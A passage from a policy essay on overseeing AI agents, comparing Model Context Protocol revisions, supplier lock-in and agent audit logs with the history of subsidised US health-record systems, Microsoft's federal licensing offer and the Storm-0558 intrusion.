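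A much larger revision followed in July 2026. Previously, the agent's software identified itself once, at the start of a session, and the server stored that identity. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of these sessions. Every request now includes the identity of the software product that sent it, so a gateway can assess each message without tracking earlier ones. Together with the token, this identity may show the register which clerk's account and which product a request came from, but if the clerk is running forty copies of the agent, it doesn't by itself show which copy made the request.

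Operators of older servers don't have to upgrade immediately, since old and new versions can be used side by side. In *The 2026-07-28 MCP Spec*, a checklist for operators, Gustavo explains that a server built to the November 2025 version still works, but several of the changes concern security, including which users may share stored replies. It is unclear how many operators have made these changes. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the project will now wait at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. This gives operators time to adapt but also keeps weaker designs in use for longer.

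The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a large installed base. The project's *One Year of MCP* (2025) describes the protocol as having become the de facto standard in less than twelve months. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software for building with MCP when it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in December 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and the server count omits servers inside organisations.

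Official standards work started later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. By then MCP had been in use for more than a year, so any official standard will have to work with it or replace it.

### Identifying, interrupting and undoing

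Chan and colleagues' proposals would fill some of the gaps that MCP leaves. A token usually identifies an agent to one service only. If the housing office's agent uses the mail system, the case files and the register, and creates a second agent to help, an investigator may find four separate trails. An agent ID would connect them. Identity binding would then verify who is responsible and attach that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it after an incident, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

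IDs also carry risks. Attackers could use them to find valuable targets, and people may have good reasons to remain anonymous. Information blocking could also take a new form, since Chan and colleagues point out that a dominant company could gain by making its ID system incompatible with its competitors'.

One office can introduce an oversight layer alone, but the layer needs a monitor that detects when somebody should intervene. If the monitor raises too many alerts, staff will ignore them. Chan and colleagues also doubt that the market will supply enough of these controls, because an AI company may not want customers to restrict activities that make it money. Token pricing creates this conflict because limiting an agent's steps also limits what its supplier earns.

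Rolling back an agent's actions requires help from whoever runs the system where it acted. Online shops, for instance, may resist because frequent reversals make demand hard to predict. Governments can overcome this resistance with laws like the US one that lets customers dispute fraudulent card payments. Chan and colleagues also warn that if mistakes are easy to undo, developers and users may do less to prevent them. They suggest insurance in which users bear part of the cost.

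An overseer also needs to know what a request will do. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that agents need interfaces built around contracts as well as protocols. In programming, a contract states what a piece of software requires and what it guarantees in return. A protocol can deliver the command "close case" without establishing whether anyone can reopen the case afterwards. Foster regards such gaps as structural, which suggests that fixing individual servers won't be enough. His argument is conceptual, though, and he doesn't measure how often these gaps cause harm.

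### Does the health-record comparison hold?

The biggest difference is that most hospitals had bought their systems before a modern shared interface for health data was ready, whereas buyers of agents can ask for MCP now. If every supplier supports MCP, none of them gains much of a lead as the number of connections grows.

However, MCP standardises the format of messages but not their meaning. One city's register might return gross yearly income and another's net monthly income, both through a tool called "get income". Incompatible health records had the same problem. A language model can often adjust by reading the tool's description, which the record software of 2011 couldn't do. A simple gateway rule against using last year's income is less flexible, and someone may have to rewrite it for every server. The shared protocol may therefore help agents connect more than it helps overseers monitor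 them.

A shared protocol doesn't remove the incentives behind information blocking either. A supplier could offer an MCP server with a few basic tools and reserve the useful ones for its own agent. It could also charge for every request, since an open protocol doesn't limit prices. Price was the blocking method that both hospitals and exchanges most often attributed to EHR suppliers in 2023.

A shared interface can also spread a weak design to everyone who uses it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. BGP doesn't verify this information. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country, accidentally sent false routing information to other networks, and made YouTube unavailable worldwide. There is a version that can verify routing information,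 but networks have been slow to adopt it. A network that leaves a common protocol can lose traffic, and it benefits from a safer one only after enough others have switched, so the flaw can persist even if no supplier obstructs the change.

### The risk of choosing a standard too early

MCP's history supports the objection that a government that imposes a standard too early may lock in the standard itself. If a government had paid only for agents that used the January 2025 version of MCP, it would have subsidised a protocol that had no authorisation rules and used a session design that the project abandoned the following year. Buyers who had just installed that version would have had reason to resist both the addition of authorisation rules and the change to sessions.

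People also don't yet agree on what they want to standardise. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared 698 threads from two Reddit forums about AI agents. In the forum for people running their own agents, human control mostly meant permissions, limits and ways to repair mistakes. In the forum about a social network for agents, it had more to do with trust and who was really speaking. The evidence is thin because both forums had been active for only about a week and a single analyst sorted the topics into themes. Even so, people probably haven't settled on one meaning of human control yet.

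The objection is much weaker against a requirement that specifies what customers must be able to do and leaves the design open. A payer could require suppliers to route every action through a point where the customer can record, limit or block it, to publish enough documentation for a competitor to connect, and to adopt security updates within a fixed time. Those conditions would have made sense in 2024 and still do after MCP's revisions. They would be harder to test than support for a named protocol, and some suppliers would probably meet them only on paper, as happened with secure emails under meaningful use.

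MCP's developers have tried to keep the protocol easy to change by moving new functions out of its core. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that these functions become optional extensions, each with its own versions, so developers can revise one without changing the rest. But central control of staff access is one of these extensions, and a supplier can comply with MCP without offering it, so a buyer who asks only for "MCP support" may not get it.

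## Suppliers and contracts: who can inspect, change or leave

A buyer who wants more than basic "MCP support" needs a rival supplier to turn to or a contract that already promises it. When the health-record bonuses began, hospitals and doctors could choose among hundreds of suppliers. By 2018, two companies' systems covered more than 70% of American hospital beds, and many hospitals had signed contracts that limited what they could share with outsiders about the software.

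### From hundreds of suppliers to a few

The early market looked healthy. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (2014) uses data from Surescripts, a network that carries prescriptions from doctors' software to pharmacies. The number of suppliers with active users on the network rose from 96 in early 2009 to 229 in early 2012. Small practices also turned to cheaper, web-based systems. Of the prescribers in small practices who adopted an EHR in 2011, between 15% and 35% chose a web-based one, compared with 6% to 12% in 2008. (The ranges are wide because the researchers couldn't classify many of the systems.)

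Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. Ten equal suppliers give 10 × 10² = 1,000, four give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. On the Surescripts network, the index fell from 1,022 in 2009 to 876 in 2012, which counts as highly competitive by US competition authorities' standards.

But the newcomers contributed little to the fall in the index. Over the same three years, the ten largest suppliers increased their combined share from 76.0% to 77.5%. In 2009, the average top-ten supplier had 27 times as many prescribers as the average supplier outside the top ten, and by 2012 it had 75 times as many. Since the top ten's combined share grew while the index fell, those suppliers must have become more equal in size.

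The hospital market, by contrast, became more concentrated. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) cites a concentration index that rose from 1,452 in 2012 to over 2,500 in 2018. Epic's share of beds rose from 20.6% to 46.5% in the same period. By the end of 2025, Epic had 43.7% of acute-care hospitals and 56.9% of their beds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Epic's main rival, Oracle Health (called Cerner until Oracle bought it in 2022), had 21.9% of hospitals, and Meditech had 14.7%. The 2025 shares of hospitals imply an index of about 2,700.

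The two sets of figures are compatible. The Surescripts data cover prescribers, many of them in small practices, and end in early 2012, while the hospital figures start that year. Some of the researchers who produced the Surescripts figures worked for ONC, which ran the certification programme they were assessing, but they acknowledged that their data showed only the programme's early stage.

The number of suppliers is a poor guide to the choices open to a large hospital, because a market can gain or lose hundreds of tiny suppliers without much effect on those choices. Batt and Appelbaum's paper for the think tank CEPR (2025) cites a fall from over 1,000 EHR suppliers in 2009 to roughly 400 in 2019. That count starts ten times higher than the Surescripts count, presumably because it includes companies with no prescribers on the network.

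### How much of this the subsidy explains

Early market shares did not last, which suggests that the bonuses did not lock hospitals into whatever they bought first. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024) reports that Epic's share of hospital beds rose from under 5% in 2005 to nearly 50% in 2019, and attributes most of its growth over the last decade of that period to hospitals that switched from other suppliers. About 8% of hospitals changed supplier in an average year, and 49% did so at least once between 2005 and 2019.

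Switching was expensive. St. Peter's Health in Montana, which has about 120 beds, spent $25 million on moving to Epic in 2023, or more than $200,000 per bed. Partners HealthCare in Boston budgeted $600 million for its move to Epic and spent $1.2 billion. Hospitals switched anyway, so switching costs alone can't explain the market's structure.

Among hospitals that switched once, 39% moved to the most common supplier in their local market. Among those that belonged to a chain, 69% moved to the chain's most common supplier. *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* (Lin, 2023) also estimated that a hospital could increase its profits by adopting the dominant local supplier's system. Arthur's model predicts this pattern when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. But *To follow the market or the parent system* (Lin, 2023) found that hospitals in chains tend to take whatever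 their chain prefers, which suggests a simpler cause. When hospitals merge, the merged company usually wants one system. An industry analyst cited in the CEPR paper attributed 15% of Epic's new business in 2022 to this.

Mergers and network effects could have concentrated the market without any subsidy. Epic had also won its most important early customer, the hospital and insurance group Kaiser Permanente, in 2003, six years before HITECH.

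The subsidy may still have contributed to market concentration in two ways. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that undemanding certification tests let in weak products, which hospitals later abandoned for those of stronger suppliers. Dix and colleagues add that rising federal requirements pushed many hospitals to replace systems that could no longer comply. On this account, the bonuses paid for systems that hospitals later replaced, and the largest suppliers won the replacement contracts. That is plausible, but none of these studies estimates how concentrated the market would have become without the payments, and Dranove and colleagues measured only the payments' effect on adoption. The subsidy probably made the market concentrate sooner, but it is much harder to argue that it caused most of the concentration.

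Leaving has become less common at the top of the market, where Epic lost one customer in 2025. KLAS Research, which surveys the industry, sampled Oracle Health customers that year, and 35% said they might leave or wanted to leave but couldn't. More than 90% of American medical students and residents train on Epic, so a hospital that chose another system would have to retrain most of its new doctors. Epic has also used non-compete agreements that affect nearly 4,500 firms, and these may keep experienced staff from helping a hospital switch systems.

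Epic's defenders say customers stay because the product is good, and its high satisfaction scores support them. Its record abroad is more mixed. Fewer than 10% of clinicians using Finland's Epic-based system agreed that it had improved the quality of care, although Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that such projects also reorganise hospitals' work and often go badly whoever supplies the software. The American figures can't show whether customers stay because they are satisfied or because they are locked in, since both groups renew.

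### Contracts that kept problems private

In 2019 a reporter asked David Bates, a specialist in the safety of electronic records at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, to point out a hazard on a screen showing a sample record with no real patient's data. Bates declined because he might have been legally liable, according to WBUR's *Electronic Health Record 'Gag Clauses' May Soon Come Off* (2019). He also said there had been cases in which he and his colleagues thought the record's design had harmed someone, but they weren't allowed to share them.

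Suppliers treated the appearance of their software as intellectual property. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* quotes a senior doctor at a large teaching hospital whose supplier wanted to approve every screenshot before publication. The policy that set these limits was also confidential. Epic told WBUR that its contracts didn't forbid criticism and that competitors could use screenshots to copy its designs. It also said that in 2018 it had approved 96% of customers' requests to share screenshots.

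A 96% approval rate is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out people who never asked, and the remaining 4% could include the most embarrassing cases. Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre on safety and design at the hospital group MedStar Health, asked Epic for permission to share videos of doctors using its software. Epic refused, so his team had to publish simulations of its screens instead. He studies problems such as records that make it easy to confuse pounds with kilograms when entering a child's weight, and he said that children had received overdoses as a result. Another screen offered 86 different orders for Tylenol to a doctor who wanted an ordinary dose for an adult man.

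Contracts also moved blame away from suppliers through hold-harmless clauses, in which the customer agrees that the supplier won't be responsible for harm that its software contributes to. Suppliers reasoned that they can't practise medicine, so clinicians should catch the software's errors. Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and the software designer David Kreda criticised these clauses in 2009. Koppel argued that faulty software creates dangers that clinicians can't foresee, according to RT Magazine. He also objected that most contracts stopped hospitals from disclosing faults, even to other hospitals using the same product. Koppel and Kreda wanted professional bodies to reject blanket hold-harmless clauses and Congress to make suppliers share responsibility for safety, much as it had with car makers and seatbelts, Penn Medicine reports.

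This is some of the best evidence that an arrangement with a supplier can block oversight. Bates and Ratwani knew what to look for and had a reason to publish it, but the supplier's rights hindered them. It is weaker evidence against the subsidy, because Koppel and Kreda described the clauses before the government had paid any bonuses. The subsidy brought suppliers thousands of new customers without first requiring them to drop the clauses.

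The government did so in 2020, through the same certification programme. Suppliers of certified software may no longer stop users from discussing its usability, security or effect on their work, according to the American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025). Users may publish the screenshots and videos they need to explain a problem. Certification therefore let the government change thousands of private contracts at once, and the government could have used it this way ten years earlier. The "operate first" defence doesn't justify this delay, because a doctor can publish a screenshot without waiting for anyone else to adopt the software.

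Lifting the ban had little visible effect at first. Bapna, Miller and Ratwani found screenshots in six of 79 relevant research articles (7.6%) before the rule and three of 40 (7.5%) after it, samples small enough to miss a modest improvement. Still, people who have learned not to share may need to hear that the rule has changed, and the American Medical Association was trying to tell them five years later.

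If the housing office's contract had a similar term making the agent's output confidential, the office couldn't show another city the case in which the agent used last year's income. A hold-harmless clause would also leave the office to compensate the tenant, even if the fault lay in the supplier's hidden instructions. The office should bear some of that cost because it decided whether a clerk would check the letters, but a supplier that pays nothing has less reason to look for the fault.

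### Microsoft's White House Offer

Customers can also find it hard to leave a supplier when no contract term requires them to stay. In August 2021, President Biden asked technology companies to help strengthen the government's cybersecurity. Russian hackers had recently used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from several federal agencies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. ProPublica investigated what followed, interviewing eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer.

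Many federal employees had a Microsoft licence called G3, which lacked the company's advanced security tools. The G5 licence included them and cost nearly 60% more. Microsoft had tried for years to sell G5 to agencies, but they balked at the price because they already had other companies' tools for some of the same jobs. The White House wanted Microsoft to include the tools in the existing licences. Microsoft wouldn't give them away permanently, so it offered them free for up to a year and supplied consultants to install them.

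The consultants were essential to the plan. Earlier that year, Microsoft had offered agencies a free trial of an advanced logging tool, but fewer accepted than it had hoped. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, explained that people don't use a free product if it is too much trouble to install it and retrain staff. This time, consultants would work inside the agencies, set up the new tools and train employees to use them. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which the free tools had made redundant.

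A free year can change an agency's decision, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose an agency pays $100 a year per employee for G3 and $40 for other companies' security tools. At $160, G5 isn't worth buying. During the free year, the agency gets the G5 tools at no charge and cancels the others, so it pays only $100. When the year ends, it can pay $160 for G5 or return to its old arrangement for $140. If reinstalling the old tools and retraining staff costs $50 per employee, the $20 yearly saving would take two and a half years to cover that expense. The agency will probably keep G5, even though it had good reason to turn it down a year earlier.

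The former salespeople said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. Microsoft also expected the upgrades to lead agencies to products that ran on Azure, its cloud service, which charges by use. Sondhi said the offer got the government "hooked on Azure".

Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, replied that the company's only aim was to answer an urgent request from the government. He said that agencies had been free to use other suppliers, that nothing guaranteed they would buy the licences, and that they kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said that it had tested several suppliers' products before deciding, but wouldn't name them.

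Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and Sondhi now works for a competitor that says it lost federal business because of the offer. Their account is still persuasive about what Microsoft intended. Three of them said that a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying when the free period ended, though Microsoft said that forecasting is a normal part of business. Their account is less persuasive about why the customers stayed, since some may have liked the product, and the upgrade probably made agencies safer from hackers in the short run.

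The legality of the free services is also disputed. Tillipman, who later criticised the OneGov prices, told ProPublica that they let the government bypass competitive bidding and locked it in for later purchases. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the free upgrades might count as an illegal gift, though he knew of no case that had applied the gift rule this way. Microsoft described the upgrades as a 100% discount on existing contracts.

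The case shows that a supplier can keep a customer without closed interfaces or restrictive clauses. Any agency could have gone back to its old tools, but only by undoing a year of installation and training. A supplier of AI agents could gain the same advantage by sending engineers to connect its product to an agency's files, even if the agency has full rights to export its data. In June 2024, Microsoft similarly offered rural hospitals a free year of its advanced security tools.

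### Four layers of dependence in AI

A customer can depend on different suppliers for an agent's model, the software that runs it, the stored data and workflows, and the cloud. The stored data and workflows include the case files, the clerks' past corrections and the rules for handling each kind of request. The cloud is the rented computing on which some or all of this runs. For the housing office, changing supplier would involve different work at each layer:

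| Layer | Work needed to change supplier | Using several suppliers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test the new model on past cases and adjust the instructions | Fairly easy if the agent's software allows it |
| Software that runs the agent | Rebuild connections, permissions and approval steps | Possible for separate tasks, awkward within one task |
| Stored data and workflows | Move files, corrections and old logs, and check that nothing is missing | Difficult, because clerks need one authoritative file per tenant |
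| Cloud | Move the systems and repeat the security review | Possible, but the office has to secure and staff each one |

Customers have more choice over the model than over any other part of an AI system. A federal agency can buy from all five companies on GSA's price list, and could send routine letters to a cheaper model and difficult cases to a better one. But an AI agent sold as a finished product may come with a single model that the customer can't replace. Even an office that can switch may stay with one model for years because nobody has time to test another.

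Model suppliers' market shares can therefore be a misleading measure of concentration. If five suppliers each had 20% of customers, the concentration index would be 2,000, well below that of the hospital-record market. But if three-quarters of those customers used the models through one company's agent software, the index for agent software would be at least 5,625 (75²). That company could decide which models its customers could use and which of the agent's steps they could see.

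Storing the data may give a supplier even more control. Health care is an early example. Companies that hold patients' records are adding AI agents to them, as Oracle Health has done with its clinical AI agent. These companies can give their own agents better access to the records than competitors' agents get.

Two lawsuits accuse Epic of similar conduct with other kinds of software. CureIS, which sells software to health-care organisations, alleges that Epic makes its customers use an Epic product wherever one exists. Particle Health, a data company, alleges that Epic cut off some of Particle's customers from records for more than six months. Epic denies the claims, and no court had ruled on them when Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote. If the claims are right, a hospital might be free to choose its AI model and still be unable to use a competitor's agent on its own records.

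Dependence on a supplier can also spread from one layer of a system to another. Microsoft used its position in office software to sell security tools, and expected those to bring customers to its cloud. An agency that accepts a free AI agent might later find that its workflows run only on that supplier's cloud. It could still change the model, but changing anything else would mean moving the whole system. A buyer that wants to be able to switch suppliers should therefore ask about each layer separately, and especially about who holds the data and workflows.

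### When one supplier makes oversight easier

Concentration can also help an overseer. If every housing office used the same agent, a regulator would have one company to question, and the company could correct a fault everywhere with one update. Epic's own staff install its systems, and its defenders say this makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Faehl made a similar case for Microsoft's security bundle, saying it closed gaps left by a mix of separate products.

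A single supplier can also bring large benefits. Dix and colleagues found that when two hospitals began using the same supplier's records system, charges for patients transferred between them fell by about 4% and readmissions among patients referred between them by about 11%. In a simulation, giving every hospital Epic's system produced 61% of the gain from perfect interoperability. But the simulation leaves out higher prices and other harm that a monopoly might cause.

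Regulators can pursue the same benefits without a monopoly. A European Union regulation that took effect in 2025 will require suppliers to prove that a health-record system can exchange data before they sell it. The requirements phase in between 2027 and 2030, so nobody knows yet how well they will work. The cost of testing could drive out smaller suppliers.

The main risk of a single supplier is that one mistake affects every customer. Suppose 100 housing offices each make 1,000 decisions a month, and a faulty update causes an AI agent to get 2% of them wrong. Tenants receive 2,000 wrong decisions in the first month if all the offices use that agent, and 200 if only ten do.

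More errors can also make a fault easier to find, but only if someone combines the reports. If one in 50 of those tenants complains, the 100 offices will receive 40 complaints in total. Most offices will receive one or none, and those that receive one will treat it as an isolated case. A supplier or regulator that saw all 40 would quickly notice the pattern, and a supplier with central control could stop the agent everywhere that day.

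To fix errors in an agent, a supplier has to be able to update it, compare errors across customers and switch off a faulty version. It doesn't need the power to stop customers from warning one another, refuse connections to competitors' products or disclaim responsibility for faults that only it can see. Those last three powers make an error more likely to last, and a buyer can refuse to grant them and still have the convenience of a single supplier.

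An office should be able to test an update before relying on it, since its own approval steps may work differently with the new version. It also needs a way to report faults without going through the supplier, which may prefer to keep them quiet. Ratwani has called for a central system for reporting safety problems with health records, like those for drugs and medical devices. A similar system for AI agents could collect the 40 complaints even if the offices used different suppliers.

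## Records of what the system did: where logs are missing

A reporting system like the one Ratwani proposes can only collect errors that someone can reconstruct, which requires a record of what the software did. From the start of the bonus programme, certified health-record software had to be able to keep such a record, but the rules did not require hospitals to leave record-keeping switched on.

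### Logs in subsidised health records

The health department had detailed advice on audit logs before Congress passed HITECH. In 2006, ONC hired the research institute RTI International to work out how to make electronic records resistant to fraud. RTI consulted hospitals, insurers and software companies and drew up 14 recommendations, which ONC published in June 2007. They contain 60 criteria, a third of which concern audit logs. The log should run whenever anyone is using the records, the hospital should keep it for as long as the clinical records, and users should not be able to alter or delete it.

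ONC put the recommendations on its website but wrote only some of them into certification. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) explains that a certified product had to have an audit log, but the log didn't have to be running at all times. Under the rules for the second stage, suppliers had to deliver the software with the log switched on, but hospitals could still switch it off.

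The "operate first" defence doesn't cover this omission, and officials couldn't say that nobody had thought of it. Of the programme's shortcomings, this comes closest to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, a kind of avoidable error.

The inspector general's staff surveyed the 864 hospitals that had received Medicare bonuses by March 2012, and 95% replied. They reported that their logs recorded the following:

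| What the log recorded | Share of hospitals (%) |
|---|---|
| Date, time and user | 100 |
| Each change to a record | 99 |
| Whether the user created, edited or viewed data | 96 |
| Each export of a document | 81 |
| The original author, when one person entered data for another | 67 |
| Each time a user switched the log off | 61 |
| The original author of copied text | 49 |
| How the data got in (typed, dictated, pasted or automated) | 44 |

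The logs were good at showing who had opened a record but much worse at showing where its contents came from. If a doctor copied a colleague's old note, including a dose that was no longer right, the log in about half of these hospitals would show who saved the new note but not who originally wrote the dose, or when. The same gaps would matter more with an AI agent, because an agent nearly always works on somebody's behalf and enters its text automatically.

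Although the rules didn't require it, 96% of hospitals said their logs ran all the time. But 44% said they could delete the log, 33% that they could disable it and 11% that they could edit it. They restricted these powers to a few people, such as system administrators. All four suppliers that the investigators interviewed said nobody could disable the logs in their products, which is hard to reconcile with the third of hospitals that said they could. The investigators didn't check either account. A hospital has little reason to tell federal fraud investigators that it switches its log off, so the 96% may be too high.

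Of the hospitals, 95% said they analysed their logs, and 46% did so monthly. The investigators visited eight hospitals. All eight used their logs to look for breaches of privacy, such as an employee opening a celebrity's record, and none used them to look for fraud. Hospitals said they had too few staff, poor training, a lack of guides from suppliers and difficulty interpreting the data.

Those obstacles are real, but they don't explain why hospitals managed to look for snooping employees and not for inflated bills. A likelier reason is that a hospital could face penalties under federal privacy law for failing to catch snooping, while a hospital that finds inflated bills in its own log has found evidence against itself. Some outsiders had a stronger motive to look, but 96% of the hospitals that let outside organisations see patient records kept the audit logs from them. An insurer's auditor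 might therefore read a note supporting an expensive bill and have no way to check whether someone had pasted it in from another visit.

The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the log run whenever the record was in use, and suggested that the government require this through certification or meaningful use. ONC and CMS agreed. By then, Medicare and Medicaid had paid out $13.5 billion.

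### A log that passed the test

Even a written requirement depends on someone properly testing whether software meets it. In 2017, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest suppliers of record software to doctors' offices, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The government contended that the company had obtained certification by concealing from the testing body that its software didn't meet the requirements (American Hospital Association, 2017).

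The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes the government's allegations against a software company. Certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the government alleged that the company had typed only the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the program. It also alleged that the software did not accurately record users' actions in the audit log, did not always record orders for scans reliably, and did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another supplier's product.

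RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds* points out that eClinicalWorks admitted no wrongdoing, so these remain allegations. The case began with a whistleblower, who received $30 million. The whistleblower's role is significant because customers are badly placed to notice a faulty log. A doctor eventually asks about a scan if the order for it disappears, but nothing looks wrong on the screen when a log entry is missing, so the office learns of the gap only when it needs the entry.

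The settlement also required the company to offer customers updated software free and, if they asked, to move their data to another supplier without charge. Certification was supposed to have secured these exit rights without a court case.

### The plan to drop the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have taken audit logs out of certification. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, these included "auditable events and tamper-resistance", "audit report(s)" and "auditing actions on health information", along with ten other privacy and security criteria on matters such as access control and encryption.

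According to the National Law Review, the aim was to remove criteria that were outdated or duplicated other regulations. Federal privacy rules already require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patients' data. But hospitals need software that can keep these logs, and certification, unlike the privacy rules, applies to the software itself.

Many of those who commented made this argument. They worried that hospitals would have to verify each product's security features themselves and that suppliers would drop features to save money. Small and rural hospitals were the most anxious because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. ONC gave way. The final rule, issued in October 2026, removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept all 13 on privacy and security, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*. (Gayed, who writes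 for investors and recommends Oracle's shares in the same article, considers the result a model of good deregulation.)

The systems already in use helped oversight here. After fifteen years of certification, every supplier had built a log and hospitals relied on it, so the requirement took little effort to keep and would have been unpopular to remove.

Two newer requirements end on 28 December 2026. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists some of them: who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Suppliers have also had to manage the tool's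 risks.

ONC said that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and anti-discrimination rules. The health department estimated that the whole rule would save $1.55 billion. A large majority of commenters opposed dropping the descriptions, and some replied that clinicians had never been the main readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety committees use the descriptions to decide whether to switch a tool on, and later to check whether it performs as the supplier promised.

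The commenters have the stronger argument. ONC kept the audit log, though a doctor on a night shift doesn't read that either. The two kinds of record also work together. Suppose a sepsis alert misses several children. The log shows that the tool gave each of them a low score, and the description shows that it learned only from adults. With the log alone, the hospital would know that the tool had failed but would have to ask the supplier why. ONC could fairly say that the design of audit logs is settled, whereas nobody yet knows the best way to describe an AI model. But it left every hospital to negotiate for the information separately, which small hospitals had said they couldn't do for security features. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's reviews.

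Health care audit logs will soon have to cover the actions of outside software as well as those of clinicians. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes a future in which such software does more than read records, using FHIR interfaces that may be combined with agent protocols such as MCP. Once an agent can write in a patient's record, how a piece of text got there becomes one of the most important questions, and only 44% of hospital logs could show this in 2012.

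### Storm-0558 and the premium log

The government had to write a rule for hundreds of products to change the logs in hospitals. A company that runs the same software for all its customers can change the log itself, as Microsoft did after a break-in in 2023.

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading email in its Exchange Online service. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

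The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June, when a rule written by its own security staff flagged unusual access in a log called MailItemsAccessed. The log recorded each time somebody opened a message and which program they used. It came with the department's G5 licence, the expensive one that Microsoft promoted through its White House Offer. An agency with a cheaper licence didn't receive these entries, so it couldn't have used such a rule. The department needed both the log and staff who had decided in advance what to look for.

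Critics asked why customers had to pay extra to find out that someone had broken into Microsoft's own service. On 19 July 2023, a week after the intrusion became public, Microsoft promised to give customers with standard licences many of the premium logs at no extra cost, and to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. By February 2024, eight months after the State Department reported the intrusion, the expanded logs were available to every federal agency that used Microsoft's auditing service.

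This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a logging gap becomes permanent once a system is widely used. Exchange Online already had millions of users, yet almost none of them had to install anything or retrain. By comparison, the inspector general was still asking for hospital logs to stay on six years after ONC published RTI's advice.

Microsoft moved quickly partly because it was already producing the entries for its premium customers. It had to store more data and give up some revenue, but it didn't have to design a new log. It was also under heavy public pressure from its largest customer. An AI company might need much longer if its product had never recorded which copy of an agent took an action, or if part of the record had to come from software that each customer runs itself. A supplier with enough control to improve everyone's log in a few months could also use that control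 to make it worse just as quickly.

The new logs also didn't cover past events, so an agency that received them in February 2024 could use them to detect later intrusions but not to find out who had read its mail the previous May. Microsoft was also missing older logs. It never established how the hackers had obtained the key, and said in September 2023 that, because of its retention policies, it no longer had logs that would show the theft.

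### What the record of one agent action should contain

The State Department needed to know who had opened a message and with what program. An AI agent's log has to answer more questions than that because the agent also chooses what to do. In the housing office, the error that led to the tenant's refusal came down to a single action, the agent's request to the payroll register for her income. A useful entry for that action would have six parts, along with the time:

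| Part | Invented example | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Tenant's email of 2 June, in a queue that the benefits manager assigned to the agent | Did the office want this done, or did the instruction come from somewhere else? |
| Which agent and version | Copy 17, model version of 4 March, office instructions version 12 | Which other cases might contain the same error? |
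| Which permission | Read access to the register for open cases, granted on 10 March | Did the agent exceed its authority, or had the office given it too much? |
| Which tool call | Income lookup, tenant 40718, year 2025 | Did the agent ask for the wrong thing? |
| What result | $38,400 for 2025 | Did the register return the wrong thing? |
| What reasoning | "No total for 2026 yet, so use the last full year" | Was this a slip, or a policy that the agent applies to everyone? |

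The tool call and the result are only useful together. If the log records only the result, $38,400, a clerk can see that it is last year's income but can't tell whether the agent asked for 2025, or asked for 2026 and received 2025 by mistake. The first error requires changing the agent, and the second requires contacting whoever runs the register. A log without the result, like the one in GSA's June draft, also can't show which error occurred.

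Logging which version of its instructions the agent used for each decision can reduce the work of correcting an error. Suppose the office changed the instructions on 28 May and this caused the error. The agent has decided 1,200 cases since April, 250 of them after the change. If every log entry includes the version, clerks can review only those 250 cases, which takes about 63 hours at fifteen minutes a case. Without it, they would have to check all 1,200, which would take 300 hours. An office that couldn't spare 300 hours would probably correct only the case of the tenant who complained.

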